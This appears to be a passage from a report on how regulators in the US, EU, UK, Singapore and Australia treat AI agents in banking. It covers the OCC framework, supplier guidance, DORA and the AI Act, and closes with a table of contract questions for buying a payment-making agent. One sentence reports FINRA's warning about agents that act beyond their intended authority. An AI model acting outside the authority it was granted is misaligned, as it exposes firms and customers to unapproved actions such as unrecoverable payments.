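Much recent guidance for US banks touches on agents, but little of it is binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its model risk guidance in April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, so it would normally cover a bank's statistical fraud filter but not an agent that releases payments.

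The guidance sets no enforceable standards. In the accompanying press release, the OCC (2026) described plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. American Banker argues that the guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own.

On 11 September 2026 the agencies also proposed a replacement for their 2023 guidance on suppliers, this time with the regulator of credit unions. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments, a month later than the original. The agencies plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance once the new text is final.

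None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists is specific to AI, but several could affect how banks treat agents:

- The 2023 guidance expects banks to keep an inventory of all their suppliers. The proposal would let them leave out many low-risk ones, such as those that do administrative or clerical tasks.
- It would drop the separate category of "critical activities". A higher-risk relationship would be one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material financial harm.
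- It would remove the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiation and monitoring.
- Examiners would give consideration to a bank's reasonable judgement about its risks.
- Banks could draw on consortiums, standard-setting organisations and the work of outside auditors.

A bank could easily leave the vendor of an invoice-paying agent off a shorter inventory because paying invoices is clerical work, even though the agent can move money. Banks would do better to choose which vendors to list by what they can access than by the type of work they do. The definition of higher risk has a similar weakness, because it is based on what happens if the service is disrupted, and an agent may do more harm when it keeps running.

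Under the proposal, banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities. A bank that used the proposal's less demanding wording to skip a test would still be liable, but without the evidence the test would have provided.

### What examiners may ask

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which partly fills the gap left by the April guidance. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", following a September executive order, and says that it used AI to help prepare the text and had a person review it.

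The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Sorting agents into tiers with the four questions would lead to the same conclusion.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may choose to document before launch and after a material change, including what the agent should and shouldn't do, who may start it, which data and systems it can access, and when a person should review or suspend it. Examiners may also consider whether the bank has tested its containment and recovery arrangements. The OCC presents this as a resource for examiners, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it,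 but a bank that expects an examination would be sensible to prepare answers on these points.

Other supervisors are asking about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed people who said US regulators were asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

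Some officials object to guidance that banks can ignore. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally, out of concern that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). For now, US banks should expect more questions about their agents but not many new rules.

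### Rules in other places

The EU has the most detailed binding rules on contracts. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers digital services generally, so an agent from an outside vendor would normally fall under it. The contract must state where the vendor processes data, whether it may subcontract important work, how the customer gets its data back if the vendor becomes insolvent, and when the customer may terminate.

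If the service supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires the contract to include rights to inspect and audit the vendor, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period at exit. The financial firm must keep and test an exit plan, and it stays fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. Most of the clauses a careful buyer would want for an agent are therefore compulsory for an EU bank, while a manufacturer buying the same agent has to negotiate for them.

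The EU's AI Act applies across industries, but its main duties on oversight and logs cover only high-risk uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Paying invoices isn't one of them. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The system's design must let those people interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

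The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A firm that plans to rely on the delay should confirm which date is in force for its use.

The UK has relied on its existing rules for financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects them to plan for a "stressed exit", such as when an important supplier suddenly fails. It also expects contracts for material outsourcing to include access and audit rights. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of AI.

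In Singapore, IMDA's framework for agents is voluntary. The Monetary Authority of Singapore sets binding outsourcing requirements for banks, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would also cover agents. In the US, FINRA's supervision rule binds brokers, who remain responsible for work they outsource. FINRA has also warned brokers about agents that act beyond their intended authority, but the warning creates no new duty.

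| Text | Who it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | Banks, for models other than generative and agentic AI | No |
| US guidance on suppliers, 2023, and its proposed replacement | Banks, with credit unions added in the proposal | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | OCC examiners | No, for banks |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Yes |
| EU AI Act duties on oversight and logs | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, from the start date for each use |
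| UK outsourcing rules | Banks and insurers | The rules are; supervisory statements set expectations |
| Singapore's outsourcing notice | Banks | Yes |
| IMDA framework | Any organisation in Singapore that uses agents | No |
| FINRA supervision rule | US brokers | Yes |

### Low-risk tasks only

The most cautious official advice, which is not binding, comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. In May 2026, they recommended that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommended managing agents within existing security frameworks, using familiar methods such as access management and incident response.

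Their reason for this caution is that standards, security tools and evaluation methods for agents are still immature. Until those improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containment and the ability to reverse actions over efficiency.

The guidance also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval on top of agreement between several agents. The agencies apparently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk work, and many already have. The OCC's framework lists payments and credit decisions among banks' normal uses of AI. Two US agencies co-wrote the advice to avoid sensitive tasks, while the OCC, also a US agency, is preparing examiners to inspect how banks use AI for them. Both positions are defensible, because the OCC has to supervise what banks do even when it goes against security specialists' advice.

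Commercial use of AI may be narrower than companies suggest. Many of the decisions that companies in Illumio's survey now leave to AI could be trivial. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends treating claims of AI adoption skeptically, since companies have no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return.

The industry's case for lighter supplier rules is strongest on paperwork. Small teams spend much of their time collecting documents that soon go out of date, and large suppliers may refuse to provide them anyway. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that US regulators themselves find that the companies behind banks' main account systems sometimes give banks little transparency. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors want to shift from checks before launch towards managing risk in real time, although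 they also want the agencies to keep robust guidance.

Real-time monitoring can't replace pre-launch checks for agents that make payments. The invoice agent could send £20,000 in six minutes, and the money might not be recoverable. A bank could reasonably drop half of its questionnaire if it spent that time testing permissions and practising a shutdown.

A firm following the six agencies' advice could start with the version of the invoice agent that only reads invoices and writes a report. That version still handles confidential emails and bank details, so the firm would have to remove or mask some of them for the task to count as non-sensitive. Letting the agent release payments would go beyond the agencies' advice, and the person responsible for the firm's money should make that decision in writing.

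### Contract questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the audit report cover the agent? | The system description, the period, any carved-out suppliers and the list of controls left to customers |
| What did outside testers find? | A dated report with the version tested, the failed controls and the fixes |
| Can the model change without notice? | A contract clause that lists the changes, the vendor's notice period from its model provider, and the dated model version in a recent log |
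| Who else runs part of the service? | A list of companies with what each one receives, matched against the agent's outgoing connections |
| Would the vendor report a wrong payment? | An incident definition that includes it, and a practice notice that reaches the firm within 24 hours |
| Can the firm suspend the agent without a penalty? | The clause, and a drill in which the vendor meets the agreed stopping time |
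| How much of the largest likely loss could the firm recover? | The liability cap beside the firm's own estimate, with written answers from both companies' insurers on one example fraud |
| Could the firm carry on if the vendor vanished today? | A recent export that clerks can use, and a list of every credential to withdraw |
| Which rules bind this firm for this use? | A short written opinion that separates law from guidance and gives the date of the next review |
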